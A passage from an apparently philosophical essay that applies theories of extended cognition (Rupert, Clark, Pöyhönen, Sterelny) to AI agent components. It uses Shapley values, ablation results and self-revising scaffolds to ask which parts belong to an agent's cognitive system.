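| Calculator alone | 50 |
| Both | 90 |

Removing the calculator lowers the score by 40 points, and so does removing retrieval. These drops sum to 80, but the two components together add only 40 points to the baseline. Retrieval finds the right amounts and the calculator adds them up. Neither helps here without the other, so removing either one eliminates the whole gain.

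The Shapley value is a standard way to divide such a gain. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. We imagine adding the components one at a time, note how much each adds when it arrives, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $B$ is the set of components that arrived before $i$, and $v$ is the score of a set. With two components, there are two orders. If retrieval comes first, it adds $50 - 50 = 0$, and the calculator then adds $90 - 50 = 40$. If the calculator comes first, it adds 0 and retrieval adds 40. So for each of them,

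$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 40) = 20$$

and the two values sum to the 40 points that the components actually add.

It is easy to read too much into this 20. It doesn't mean that the agent would lose 20 points without the calculator, because it would lose 40. It also doesn't mean that the calculator did half the thinking. It is a fair division of the credit, averaged over situations that may never occur in practice. Quite different agents can produce the same division:

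| How the components interact | Neither | Retrieval alone | Calculator alone | Both | Cost of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Each helps independently | 50 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Either is enough | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |

An engineer who wants to save money can safely delete one component from the agent in the bottom row, but deleting one from the agent in the top row would severely harm its performance. She can't tell from the Shapley values which agent she has. The bottom row is an example of the redundancy problem from the discussion of stored text.

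The order of addition matters in real agents too. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) added components to a small model that answers questions about images. Its score rose from 37.1 to 40.8 with tools, to 44.2 with a layer that presents the tools' results more clearly, to 44.9 with a memory for text and data, and to 47.1 when the memory also kept images. The last gain, of 2.2 points, applies only to an agent that already has the other components. Without tools to produce new images, an image memory would presumably add much less.

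Researchers have used Shapley values for agents since at least 2025, when *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* divided credit among planning, reasoning and action modules. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that engineers often add to an agent. In the main experiment, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions that require facts from several documents, and Liu scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one.

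| Component | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

The values sum to 0.164, which matches, apart from rounding, the rise from 0.047 with no components to 0.210 with all five. Two values are negative, so on average the model did worse when Liu added those components. In ten repetitions, the model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components.

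Liu also reports that some components can hurt or help depending on which others are present. Structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 when the model had only tools, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when the model also had planning and reflection. This reversal may be mostly luck, because the 0.254 comes from a single run and the same combination averaged 0.170 over ten runs.

Planning can still help agents, since it was the most useful part of the Battleship player. There, planning was a program that compared possible moves, whereas in Liu's experiment it was a short instruction to plan, inside the same prompt as the other components. This bundled design measures the effect of the instruction, but not how much the model plans without it. Extra components also did less harm to a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five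 components.

### A contribution is not yet membership

Tool use has by far the largest value in Liu's table (0.177), partly because the block of text that describes the search tools also tells the model which command submits its final answer. As Liu acknowledges, removing that block takes away both the tools and the proper way to submit an answer. The figure therefore combines two effects that Pöyhönen's criterion separates. Searching affects which answer the model gives, while the submission command seems more like an enabling condition, since the model needs it to register any answer, right or wrong.

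The power supply makes the same point more sharply. Suppose we count it as a component of the invoice agent, along with the model, retrieval and the calculator, and suppose the agent scores 0 without power and 0 without the model. Removing either costs all 90 points. The Shapley value can't separate them either. The first 50 points require both power and the model, so these two share them equally. The other 40 require all four components, so each gets 10:

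| Component | Cost of removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 90 | 25 + 10 = 35 |
| Model | 90 | 25 + 10 = 35 |
| Retrieval | 40 | 10 |
| Calculator | 40 | 10 |

By either measure, the power supply is exactly as important as the model and far more important than the calculator. Retrieval and the calculator have also dropped from 20 to 10, although we changed only our list of the agent's parts. Both measures require that list as an input, so we can't use either to decide what should be on it.

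To separate enabling conditions from differential influences, we need experiments that leave the component running. The content test is the most direct, since the agent's total changes with the calculator's figure but not with its voltage. A sham like the one Zhang and colleagues used is a similar test for text, because it keeps the length and format but destroys the information.

When a component does two jobs, an experimenter can remove the part that does one and keep the part that does the other. For Liu's tool block, that would mean deleting the search tools and keeping the submission command. If the score stayed low, searching mattered, and if it recovered, most of the block's apparent contribution came from being able to submit an answer.

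It also helps to record how the agent fails, not just how often. Without power, it returns nothing on any task, while without the calculator it still names the right supplier and currency but gets some of the totals wrong. A benchmark that scores both failures as zero hides this difference.

The content test is harder to apply to control code, because a planner doesn't return a fact that we can alter, but we could change how it chooses. If someone rewrote the Battleship planner to favour the left half of the board and its shots moved left, that would show that the planner shapes the play rather than merely permitting it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, though the result is easy to guess from what we know of how the planner chooses its shots.

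The language model in that agent is a harder case. Its measured contribution to winning is roughly zero, but Pöyhönen's criterion sets no minimum contribution. If the outcome of even one game depended on the model's advice, the model would belong in an explanation of that game. To check for such a game, someone could replay the games from each turn on which the agent consulted the model, substitute a different revision, and see whether any losses became wins.

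## Components that change or disappear

The planner in the Battleship agent was the same program in every game. Many agents have parts that don't last that long. An agent may write a scratch file at the start of a session and delete it at the end, or revise its own instructions after every task. Rupert thinks a cognitive system has to last, so he would exclude most of these parts. Andy Clark thinks people assemble their cognitive systems as needed, so a part can belong to the system even if it exists for only a minute.

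### The case for a lasting system

Rupert's argument from simplicity also supports the view that a cognitive system lasts. It starts from the consistent results that psychologists get when they study individuals and vary the materials. For example, people tend to rate many kinds of statement as more likely to be true if they have heard them before. Such results make sense if each person contains a fairly stable system.

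Rupert also argues that a second, extended system would add nothing to the explanation. For instance, Scrabble players rearrange their tiles to help them think of words, and Clark and Chalmers treat this rearranging as part of the players' thinking. Rupert thinks the player's internal system and its interactions with the tiles already explain what the player does.

Rupert would accept an extended system that was integrated in the same way as the internal one, so he has to explain what that integration is. He draws on successful models of individual minds, which, whatever their school, separate a lasting architecture from things that contribute only temporarily. Even Rodney Brooks's robots, which have no central controller, have an architecture that is clearly distinct from the things they only encounter, such as walls and soda cans.

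A person's brain outlasts most notebooks, but an AI agent's notes file can stay in use while developers replace the model several times. So even if Rupert is right that a cognitive system must last, that requirement doesn't justify including the model in the system and excluding the file.

### Conditional probability of co-contribution

Rupert thinks flexibility is central to intelligence. People are reluctant to call a chess program intelligent if it can do nothing but play chess. He explains human flexibility by supposing that many mechanisms can work together in different combinations, so a cognitive system is a set of mechanisms that contribute, in overlapping groups, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. His criterion, the conditional probability of co-contribution, makes this exact. The corrected text of 2019 sets it out in seven steps:

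1. Take one subject at one time. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any kind of intelligent behaviour, and form every set of two or more of them.
2. For each set and each kind of behaviour, divide the set into two groups in every possible way. Find the probability that one group contributes, given that every member of the other group does.
3. Rank all these probabilities.
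4. Find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
5. Count how often each mechanism appears in the entries above the gap, and rank the mechanisms by this count.
6. Find the statistically significant gap in this second ranking.
7. The cognitive system consists of all and only the mechanisms above the second gap.

The list grows fast, because a set of $k$ mechanisms yields $2^k - 2$ probabilities. In Rupert's example, four mechanisms help a person avoid obstacles. One detects edges, one judges distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, one judges shape from shading, and one controls movement. The six pairs yield 12 probabilities, the four triples yield 24, and the full set yields 14, so the list has 50 probabilities for just one kind of behaviour.

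Some of the 50 are lower-level than others. If shape-from-shading is contributing, edge detection almost certainly is too. But movement control can contribute without either, for example when someone crosses a familiar room in the dark.

### A log of 100 tasks

In a hypothetical log of 100 tasks of one kind, such as totalling invoices, the model contributed to all 100, the notes to 90 and the calculator to 20. Both the notes and the calculator contributed to 18. When the model contributes, the notes therefore contribute with probability 0.90 and the calculator with probability 0.20.

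Three components form three pairs and one triple, which yield 12 probabilities.

| Probability | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | Model given notes; model given calculator; model given notes and calculator |
| 0.90 | Notes given model; notes given calculator; notes given model and calculator; model and notes given calculator |
| 0.20 | Calculator given model; calculator given notes; calculator given model and notes; model and calculator given notes |
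| 0.18 | Notes and calculator given model |

The obvious gap is between 0.90 and 0.20, with seven entries above it. The model and the notes each appear in six of those entries, and the calculator appears in five.

The calculator scores much higher than its 0.20 would suggest, because Rupert counts a mechanism whichever side of "given" it is on. The agent seldom uses the calculator, but when it does, it always uses the model and nearly always uses the notes. Rupert would object that one kind of task is far too few, because he says the criterion needs a subject with a reasonably wide range of behaviour. Suppose the agent also does five other kinds of task, such as drafting letters, where it nearly always uses the model and the notes together and never uses the calculator. Each kind adds two high entries, model given notes and notes given model. The counts become 16 for the model, 16 for the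 notes and 5 for the calculator, which now scores far below the other two because it is a special-purpose tool.

Now go back to the original 100 tasks and suppose that "the notes" were really ten session files. The agent used each file in nine tasks and then deleted it. Given the model, each file contributes with probability

$$\frac{9}{100} = 0.09$$

which is less than half the calculator's figure. If each file shared at least one task with the calculator, only the entries with probability 1 remain above the gap, and the counts change completely.

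| How we count | Model | Notes | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of task, notes as one component | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Six kinds of task, notes as one component | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| One kind of task, each file separately | 21 | 2 for each file | 11 |

This example is too small to produce a statistically significant gap, so the counts only indicate a direction. But that direction reverses depending on how we count, even though the agent did the same work. If we count the notes as a single role, they tie with the model, but if we count each successive occupant of that role separately, they fall far behind a calculator that the agent hardly uses. Whoever draws up the list in the first step has to choose how to count before calculating any probabilities.

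The last row has two gaps, between 21 and 11 and between 11 and 2. Rupert allows for this, and says the most interesting claims about extension concern the most tightly integrated group. Here that group would contain only the model.

### Light, modules and ageing brains

Rupert's reply to Colin Klein suggests which way of counting he would choose. Klein objected that ambient light contributes to everything people do by sight, so the criterion seems to make light part of the cognitive system. Oxygen is easier to exclude because it supports every process in the body, including digestion, so its contribution to thinking isn't distinctive. The same reasoning would exclude an agent's electric power. But light plays a role in vision that it doesn't play elsewhere. Rupert answers that a cognitive system is a lasting collection of *particular* mechanisms, and each photon interacts with a person only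 once, so none contributes repeatedly.

This reply also excludes the figure 4,200 that the calculator returned, which seems right because that figure was in the context window for only one run. But if we must count particular things, it seems we should count each session file separately, and perhaps each copy of the model too. If a provider runs the same weights on fifty machines, each copy may contribute to only two of the 100 tasks, and the model is then split into separate components, as the notes were.

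One solution is to treat the storage as the component and each file as one of its *states*. The storage persists while its contents change, much as brain mechanisms persist while their activity changes. The storage then counts as contributing to all 90 tasks. This seems the better description if the same code reads all ten files in the same way, though the criterion doesn't require this description.

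Klein also worried about mechanisms that inhibit others, such as executive control, which may contribute to many tasks without regularly accompanying any particular mechanism. Rupert replies that executive control accompanies almost everything. When a person is writing, for example, something is probably keeping her on task. Like Pöyhönen, he also assumes that causes explain why one thing happened rather than another. If somebody reported the colour of a shape rather than its size, the mechanism that suppressed the answer about size contributed to that result. A rule that stops an agent from paying more than a set limit could count as a contributor in the same way.

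Clark objected that the brain might consist of largely isolated modules. The criterion could then split one mind into several if it measures how much mechanisms interact. Rupert answers that mechanisms only have to contribute to the same behaviour, which they can do without interacting, just as two people may regularly give to the same charity without influencing each other.

This accommodates modular minds, but it makes the criterion a rather weak measure of integration. In the invented log, the notes contributed to 18 of the 20 tasks that used the calculator, or 90%. That is also their rate across all 100 tasks, so use of the notes is statistically independent of use of the calculator. The notes score well only because the agent uses them nearly all the time. In *Cognitive systems and the supersized mind*, Rupert (2011) wonders whether Clark had found better measures of integration than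 his own, though he expects they would still favour the internal system.

Felipe de Brigard's objection bears most directly on components that change. As people age, the brain activity for certain tasks tends to shift from the back of the cortex to the front. De Brigard argues that a criterion based on how often mechanisms have worked together would not keep up with such changes. Rupert replies that conditional probabilities don't depend on how often something happens. For example, he has been to only two concerts by the band Yes, but the singer Jon Anderson was at both, so the probability that he sees Anderson, given that he is at a Yes concert, is 1.

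He also calculates what happens when a mechanism falls out of use. Suppose it used to work with twelve others, and all the probabilities were high in both directions. It then appears 24 times above the gap. Once it stops contributing, the probability that it contributes given that any one of the others does falls towards zero. The probability that each of the others contributes given that it does can stay high, because the only evidence comes from past cases in which it contributed. It therefore keeps 12 appearances, which may be few enough to exclude it.

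Rupert concedes that an old record can still mislead, so he amends the criterion to depend on what a mechanism *would* contribute if various realistic situations arose now. Under this version, a mechanism that is no longer connected drops from 24 to 0.

The amendment suits software because an engineer can often set up such situations and observe the results. A tool stops counting as a component as soon as she uninstalls it, regardless of how much use the log records. Similarly, a tool that she installed an hour ago could qualify before it has done anything, if it is ready to help with many kinds of task. Rupert still wants the system to last, but under his amended criterion each component must be versatile and available and no longer needs a long history.

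### Systems built for one task

Clark's opposing view rests on what he calls the principle of ecological assembly, which Rupert quotes. It says that a clever thinker facing a problem usually puts together whatever combination of resources solves it well enough with the least effort. The organism remains at the centre, but the system around it grows and shrinks as the organism picks up and drops resources. On this view, we should expect an intelligent system's parts to change, so the fact that they do is no objection.

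In *How to Situate Cognition*, Wilson and Clark describe "transient extended cognitive systems" and classify extended systems partly by how long they last. Someone who works out a new brainteaser with pen and paper may form a system that never occurs again. An experienced crossword solver forms a familiar kind of system with each new puzzle. Other systems are more or less permanent. To be part of such a system, a resource has to be integrated into the person's thinking instead of merely supplying input to it, and Wilson and Clark accept that this depends partly on what the system is for. For example, an amplifier that helps a radio receive and play signals improves the radio, whether it sits inside or outside the case.

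Their best argument for taking temporary systems seriously comes from research on movement. In 1988 Bingham described "task-specific devices", temporary combinations of a body and its surroundings. A person's muscles, joints and nerves can interact in an enormous number of ways. When she carries a paint pot by its handle, the task restricts those possibilities, so she and the pot together behave more simply than her body alone. Bingham therefore recommended starting with the combination and then working out what each bodily system contributes.

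Wilson and Clark propose studying thinking with the same strategy. A good diagram restricts the steps a reasoner can take, so by studying people with diagrams, psychologists may discover what the brain does well and what it relies on the diagram to do. Much of the most distinctive human reasoning also happens when people temporarily combine with maps, compasses, notes and software.

This is an argument from simplicity against Rupert. If the temporary whole is easier to describe than its lasting core, starting with the core doesn't necessarily give a psychologist a simpler theory. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert complained about a proliferation of short-lived systems but did not dismiss them outright. He asked their defenders to show that such systems are useful for studying cognition, which Wilson and Clark do to some extent.

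Rupert can still reply that a psychologist may study a person using a diagram without calling the diagram part of the person's cognitive system, just as physiologists study people on treadmills without calling the treadmill part of the body. So the argument gives a good reason to investigate temporary combinations, but a weaker reason to call them cognitive systems.

### The scratch file and the habit

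Pöyhönen's differential influence criterion doesn't mention duration, so it can apply to a component that existed for only one episode. Suppose the invoice agent receives sixty invoices, too many for its context window. It works through them in groups, keeps a running subtotal in a scratch file, and deletes the file when it finishes. The subtotal in the file is 81,300 when it should be 83,100, so the final total is 1,800 too low. The agent delivered this total rather than the correct one because the file held 81,300 rather than 83,100. Under the criterion, the file, which existed for only forty seconds, is therefore part of the system that explains the result.

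This explanation is precise and accurate, but it is of little use for any other night. It does badly on the explanatory virtue of non-sensitivity because the dependence it describes ended when the agent deleted the file. A more general claim, that an error in the subtotal produces an equal error in the total, holds for every batch and every scratch file.

Perhaps we should count the agent's stable habit of keeping a subtotal as part of the cognitive system, but not the files that come and go. Clark's principle describes a tendency to recruit things, which can last even if the things it recruits do not. Rupert could accept this tendency as part of the lasting architecture.

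The proposal accounts for some differences in performance but misses others. A similar agent loses track of long batches, while this one totals them correctly because it habitually keeps a subtotal. No particular file explains that difference. But the habit can't explain why tonight's total is 1,800 too low, because the agent kept a subtotal tonight as it does every night. The number in the file explains the error. Explaining both the agent's general success and tonight's error therefore requires both the habit and the number in the file.

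The proposal to include the habit is also more conservative than it sounds, because it means including the components responsible for the habit, and in this agent those components last anyway. A habit is a pattern in what the model, the prompt and the control loop do together, not a separate part that an engineer can remove. If she deleted the instruction to keep a subtotal and the agent still kept one, the habit would lie in the model's weights or in the loop.

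### Scaffolds that revise themselves

Some recent agents have their recruiting habit written down in a document. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that revises part of itself after each task. The tools and basic instructions stay fixed. When a task ends, an evaluator scores it, and a language model follows a fixed protocol, the Evolution-SOP, to turn failures into repairs. The repairs go into a memory of what went wrong and how to recover, and into a graph that links situations to the steps that should follow them. For the next task, the software retrieves up to three relevant entries from each.

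In one case, an agent kept concluding that it should transfer a customer to a human but never called the transfer tool. The scaffold stored the missing step, and in the next cycle the agent retrieved it and called the tool.

Du and colleagues tested the scaffold with GPT-5.2 on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Success on the shop's tasks rose from 57.0% to 74.6%, 79.8% and 86.0% over three cycles, while the memory for those tasks grew to 198 entries. Each cycle seems to repeat the same tasks. If so, some entries may have helped because they came from the task being repeated, so the results don't show how well the repairs would work on new tasks.

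| Version | Average success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scaffold | 83.1% | |
| Generic update procedure instead of the Evolution-SOP | 73.4% | −9.7 |
| No memory | 77.3% | −5.8 |
| No graph | 79.5% | −3.6 |

The procedure for writing repairs made more difference than either the memory or the graph, where the repairs are stored. This fits only loosely with the idea that stable habits matter more than the parts they produce, because the procedure affects the agent's behaviour only through what it writes in those two stores. Du and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The 83.1% average also includes the airline score from the second cycle, 88.0%, which fell to 86.0% by the third.

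Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness²*, go further and give each task its own scaffold. The agent first tries every task with the same basic scaffold. A second model, the editor, reads the record of that run and proposes two revised scaffolds, one with better working procedures and one with more knowledge of the subject. The agent tries both on the same task. The editor then compares the runs and combines the changes that seem to have helped, and the agent does the task once more with the combined scaffold. The system has no access to correct answers at any stage. It saves the adopted scaffold in a library, with any lessons the runs support, and starts the next task from the basic scaffold.

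The scaffold used for a task therefore lasts only for that task, unless the editor later copies parts of it. It can still explain much of what happens in the task. In one coding task, the agent wrote its tool calls as plain text, so the tools never ran, and it scored 60. The editor added guidance that forbade this, and the next run scored 100. Two runs could differ by luck, but the agent's tool use changed just as the guidance required.

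Later tasks seldom reuse these parts unchanged. Xu and colleagues compared each revised file with the library available at the time and found some material from the library in 22% of the revised files on legal and office tasks, and in 47% on JobBench, a benchmark of professional work. But only 2% to 10% of revised files kept at least half their lines from an earlier entry. Rupert's criterion would probably exclude nearly all the individual files, while the model, the basic scaffold and the editor would fit it much better.

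### Deleting a part and growing without it

Xu and colleagues ran two sets of removals that measure different things. In one set, they deleted parts from scaffolds that the editor had finished improving, and did not let the editor revise them again. The scores are averages for WorkBuddy-Bench, a benchmark of coding, web and office tasks.

| Finished scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 80.8 |
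| Without skills | 75.5 |
| Without scripts | 77.1 |
| Without added prompts | 79.3 |
| Basic scaffold, never improved | 72.4 |

In the other set, they changed the improvement process and reran it from the start. This version used a smaller search, so the complete system scored 77.5. It scored 74.4 without the library, 74.6 when the two proposals no longer had separate purposes, and 75.9 when the editor had to choose one proposal instead of combining them. The complete system's score had a standard deviation of 2.5 across three runs, so the last difference could easily be noise.

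To see why the two kinds of removal can disagree, let $\mathcal{K}$ be the kinds of component that a self-revising system may use, and let $\mathcal{H}^*(\mathcal{K})$ be the scaffold it ends up with. With $\Phi$ for performance, as in the ordinary removal test, the two losses for a component $i$ are

$$\Delta_i^{\text{delete}} = \Phi(\mathcal{H}^*(\mathcal{K})) - \Phi(\mathcal{H}^*(\mathcal{K})_{-i})$$

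$$\Delta_i^{\text{adapt}} = \Phi(\mathcal{H}^*(\mathcal{K})) - \Phi(\mathcal{H}^*(\mathcal{K} \setminus \{i\}))$$

Suppose the invoice agent scores 90 with its calculator, and 50 if an engineer deletes the calculator from the finished scaffold. If the agent had instead revised itself without a calculator from the start, it might have learned to add every column twice and compare the results, and scored 85. Both 40 and 5 points are then correct measures of the calculator's contribution, the first compared with the finished agent after the deletion and the second compared with an agent that developed without a calculator.

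If a system always found the best scaffold available, the loss after adapting could never be larger than the loss from deletion, because the system could always use the finished scaffold without the missing part. Real systems may not find the best scaffold. When Xu and colleagues had the editor revise scaffolds with no trial runs and no library, the score on coding tasks fell from 73.4 to 63.2, so the agent would have done better with no revision.

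Running the whole process without the library lowered the score by 3.1 points. But the agent can't access the library's files during the final run, so deleting them at that point would change nothing. The library helps explain why the system produces good scaffolds, but a finished scaffold can do its task without it, much as an adult can remember things without the caregiver who shaped their memory decades ago.

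Pöyhönen's criterion matches deletion more closely, since we intervene on one component and leave the others as they are. The loss that remains after the system adapts shows whether it needs that component to acquire the capacity or could have acquired it another way. Ageing brains pose the same problem. If an older person does a task with frontal areas that she didn't rely on at twenty, the areas at the back of her brain may still have contributed when she was younger.

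Du and colleagues switched off both the retrieval of memories and the writing of new ones, so the rest of their scaffold presumably evolved without a memory. Their 5.8-point loss is therefore what remained after the scaffold adapted, whereas Xu and colleagues measured their 5.3-point loss after removing skills, before the scaffolds were revised again. The two losses are similar in size but not directly comparable. Neither paper reports both tests for the same component, so we don't know how much of the 5.3 points the editor could have recovered by revising the scaffolds without skills.

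An agent that keeps revising itself can also repair the damage during an experiment. Suppose an invoice agent does one task a day for the same supplier and writes down every correction it receives. On Monday an engineer deletes its note to use euros. The agent gives the wrong currency, the accountant corrects it, and the agent writes the note again. Its success rate falls from 100% to 80% in a five-day test, but only to 99% in a hundred-day test. The missing note explains Monday's mistake, but to explain Tuesday's correct answer, the engineer also has to mention the agent's habit of writing down corrections.

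## Components that can be swapped

When an agent writes a new scratch file for each batch of invoices, each file does the same job. That job is a *role*, and whatever does it at a given time is its *occupant*. Many parts of an agent, including the model, are occupants that an engineer could swap for something equivalent.

### Two search services

Suppose a company's agent answers staff questions about travel rules, and the company can buy web search from service A or service B. The agent gets 1,000 questions, and 600 of its answers depend on the search results.

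| Change | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Remove search | 600 |
| Exchange A for B, with identical results | 0 |
| Exchange A for B, with different results on 5% of queries | At most 50 |

Using service A rather than no search explains 600 answers, but using service A rather than service B explains none if both return the same documents. Pöyhönen's contrastive test therefore counts searching as part of the cognitive system but doesn't determine which service should do it.

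If the services differ on 5% of the 1,000 questions, the choice of service can explain an outcome only on those 50. For example, A might return this year's limit on hotel prices and B last year's. The agent then gave the right limit rather than the old one because the company had bought A. For the other 950 questions, the choice of service is still irrelevant.

Engineers can add, remove or exchange the components that fill a role, but not the role itself. A system includes search service A today because A does the searching, and it may include B instead tomorrow. But as long as the results are the same, an explanation of the agent's answers doesn't need to mention which service it used.

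### How coarsely to describe a cause

Philosophers discuss this as the problem of proportional causes. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but it wasn't required, because she would have pecked at crimson too. Its being coloured was required but not enough, because she ignores blue. Its being red was both required and enough, so Yablo takes the redness to be the cause.

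For the travel agent, "service A was running" is too specific, like "scarlet", because service B would have produced the same answer. "Some tool returned some text" is too general, like "coloured". The proportional description is that a tool returned the document with the current hotel limit.

James Woodward, whose theory of explanation Pöyhönen uses, has a version of the same idea. He thinks a description of a cause should give only the conditions under which the effect would have been different. He treats a claim that fails this standard as less informative rather than false. On that reading, the claim that service A explains the answer is true but includes an irrelevant detail. Pöyhönen accepts the general point, since he takes philosophers of science to agree that irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse.

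Proportionality still leaves us with a choice because, as Laura Franklin-Hall has objected, the result depends on which alternatives we list. If an experimenter uses only scarlet and cyan, "scarlet" fits the pigeon's behaviour as well as "red" does. Similarly, an engineer who compares service A only with an outage will find that "service A" fits the answers perfectly. She has to know that service B exists, and what it returns, to see that the name is too specific.

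We can also describe the role in more detail. On the 50 questions where the services differ, we could say that the occupant matters, or that the role is "searching an up-to-date index" and B doesn't fill it. Both describe the same facts. If we keep adding such details, eventually only A can fill the role, and the distinction between role and occupant disappears. If we describe the role more broadly, as "supplying the answer", the model's weights can fill it too whenever they contain the fact.

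How we judge a swappable part depends on how finely we describe it, and the right level of detail depends on who is asking. A manager deciding whether to renew the contract with A needs to know about the 5% of cases where it differs from B. Someone explaining why the agent can answer travel questions is better served by a coarser description, which will still hold after the company changes supplier.

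### Resources that fit one user

Some philosophers think that being easy to replace counts against a resource being part of a cognitive system. Kim Sterelny (2010) regards cases like Otto's notebook as extreme examples of something much more common, the support people get from their surroundings. He distinguishes resources by how far a person can rely on them, whether they are *individualised* (the user has fitted them to herself) and *entrenched* (she has also adapted to them), and whether one person or many use them. The idea of an extended mind is most plausible for a trusted, individualised and entrenched resource with a single user. A blind person's stick, with a length and balance that suit its owner, comes close. A library copy of a textbook doesn't, because any other copy would do, though years of notes in the margins could make one copy harder to replace.

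Richard Heersmink (2015) treats integration as a matter of degree, with eight dimensions: information flow, reliability, durability, trust, individualisation, how effortlessly people use the resource, how easily they understand the information it provides, and how much using it transforms their own abilities. A resource can score high on some and low on others, and he sets no threshold at which it becomes part of the mind.

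By these standards, the invoice agent's calculator is a generic resource. Its notes file is individualised, since another company's notes would be useless to the agent, but it isn't clearly entrenched. Entrenchment requires the resource's user to change, and a model with frozen weights doesn't change however often it receives the file. The adaptation has to happen in the agent's other files or in training. OpenAI, for example, trains its models with their private reasoning retained, which fits them to one kind of scaffold before anybody uses them.

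### Neurons are replaceable too

Functionalists reply that a memory or a belief is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. If a surgeon replaced one of Inga's neurons with a device that responded to every signal in the same way, her memory of the museum's address should work as before. Nobody would infer that the original neuron had been outside her memory. Memory chips are even easier to replace, yet they are still parts of the computer.

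The reply fits Clark's reading of the parity principle. Boghitoi (2015) explains that Clark intends it as an invitation to give internal and external elements an equal opportunity to count as part of a cognitive system, not as a demand that they work alike. An external part may even do something quite unlike anything the brain does. On this reading, a notebook can't be excluded for being replaceable if a neuron that is replaceable in the same sense is included.

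But "replaceable" has two senses here. The surgeon's device is an exact functional duplicate, down to the strength of each connection. Anything could be replaced by such a duplicate, including the blind person's stick, so replaceability in this sense can't distinguish parts from non-parts. By "replaceable", Sterelny means that an ordinary substitute would work just as well without being fitted to the user. Almost any calculator would, but a neuron with the wrong connections would not. The functionalist reply therefore refutes the argument that parts must be irreplaceable, but not Sterelny's argument.

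The memory chip is a better counterexample to Sterelny's view, because it is generic and still part of the computer. Sterelny could answer that the computer is not a model for a mind, or that the chip's contents are individual even though the chip is not. The second answer would also let the notes file count as part of the system, since its contents are individual even if the disk that stores it is not. The calculator still wouldn't count, because it has no individual contents.

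Functionalists also have to decide how finely to describe a role, as they did with the two search services, because functionalism alone doesn't determine the level of detail. Otto's notebook fills the role of a memory if that role is to supply an address when someone needs it, but not if the role includes the interference that Rupert found in experiments on word pairs.

### Exchanging the model

If the model is one component among others, engineers should be able to swap it too. De Macedo says that a harness doesn't need any specific model, and he counts switching models as one of its control mechanisms. When a call fails, the control loop can retry it with another model mid-task. Smart and colleagues call the technique behind Digital Andy's store "model agnostic" and say that it works just as well with newer GPT models, without any change to the stored text. They tested only the older model,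 though, and a newer one may have learned more of Clark's philosophy in training, which would make the store more redundant.

In *Battery-Sim-Agent*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed. Their agent estimates properties of a battery that are hard to measure directly, such as the porosity of its electrodes. It runs a physics simulator, compares the resulting curves with target data, proposes new values, and records the outcome in a memory for the next round. They tried three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, then tested the largest with parts of the scaffold removed. Each version worked on the same eight cases for 15 rounds. They measured error as the average percentage difference between the final simulated curves and the targets.

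| Model | Scaffold | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Complete | 30.08% |
| 14 billion | Complete | 4.02% |
| 32 billion | Complete | 3.33% |
| 32 billion | No background knowledge about batteries | 5.44% |
| 32 billion | A single error score instead of detailed feedback | 6.64% |
| 32 billion | No memory | 32.94% |

Replacing the smallest model with the middle one lowers the error by 26.06 percentage points, but replacing the middle one with the largest lowers it by only 0.69. "The agent used the 32-billion-parameter model" is therefore too specific an explanation of the low error, because the middle model would have done nearly as well. A proportional explanation would be that the agent used a model above some level of ability, which this family reaches somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

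The largest model without memory did slightly worse than the smallest model with it, which makes it hard to regard the memory as a mere accessory. But this doesn't show that memory matters more than the model. Chen and colleagues removed the memory but could only replace one model with another, because the agent can't run without a model.

Eight cases are also very few for averages like these, since one case with an error of 240% and seven with no error would average 30%. Errors varied widely in the study's main experiments too, where the version with OpenAI's o3 averaged 12.60% on one set of tasks for the same battery type, with a standard deviation of 24.5. The ranking of models also changed between tasks. An agent with the open model GPT-OSS had a lower error than the o3 version when estimating long-term wear (1.37% against 1.77%), but a higher one on seven real batteries (8.75% against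 3.46%).

The component that proposes the values doesn't have to be a language model. On one case, Chen and colleagues used an ordinary search algorithm called differential evolution instead, and it reached an error of 1.00%. One case isn't enough to tell which is better in general. The detailed feedback that helped the language model raised the algorithm's error to 3.68%, so what one component contributes can depend on what fills another component's role.

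### Moving skills and memories to another model

In 2026, researchers ran many experiments on the opposite arrangement, in which the same file is given to a different model. Whether this is possible depends on the file's format. *SkillFM* (2026) notes that skills stored as adjustments to one model's weights don't carry over to models with an incompatible design. Its own skills are text, written by a generator trained on a Qwen model's experience. They raised the success rates of GPT, Llama and Mistral models on simulated household tasks by 21.5 to 43.4 points.

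Text written for one model usually helps another. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills that Claude Opus 4.6 developed raised the pass rates of six other models on SkillsBench by about 35 to 44 points. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), notes that a MiniMax model wrote reduced Claude's errors in correcting transcripts from 6.68% to 6.08% of words. *SkillCraft* (2026) tested every pairing of four models on eight hard tasks, and Claude's skills succeeded every time, whichever model used them.

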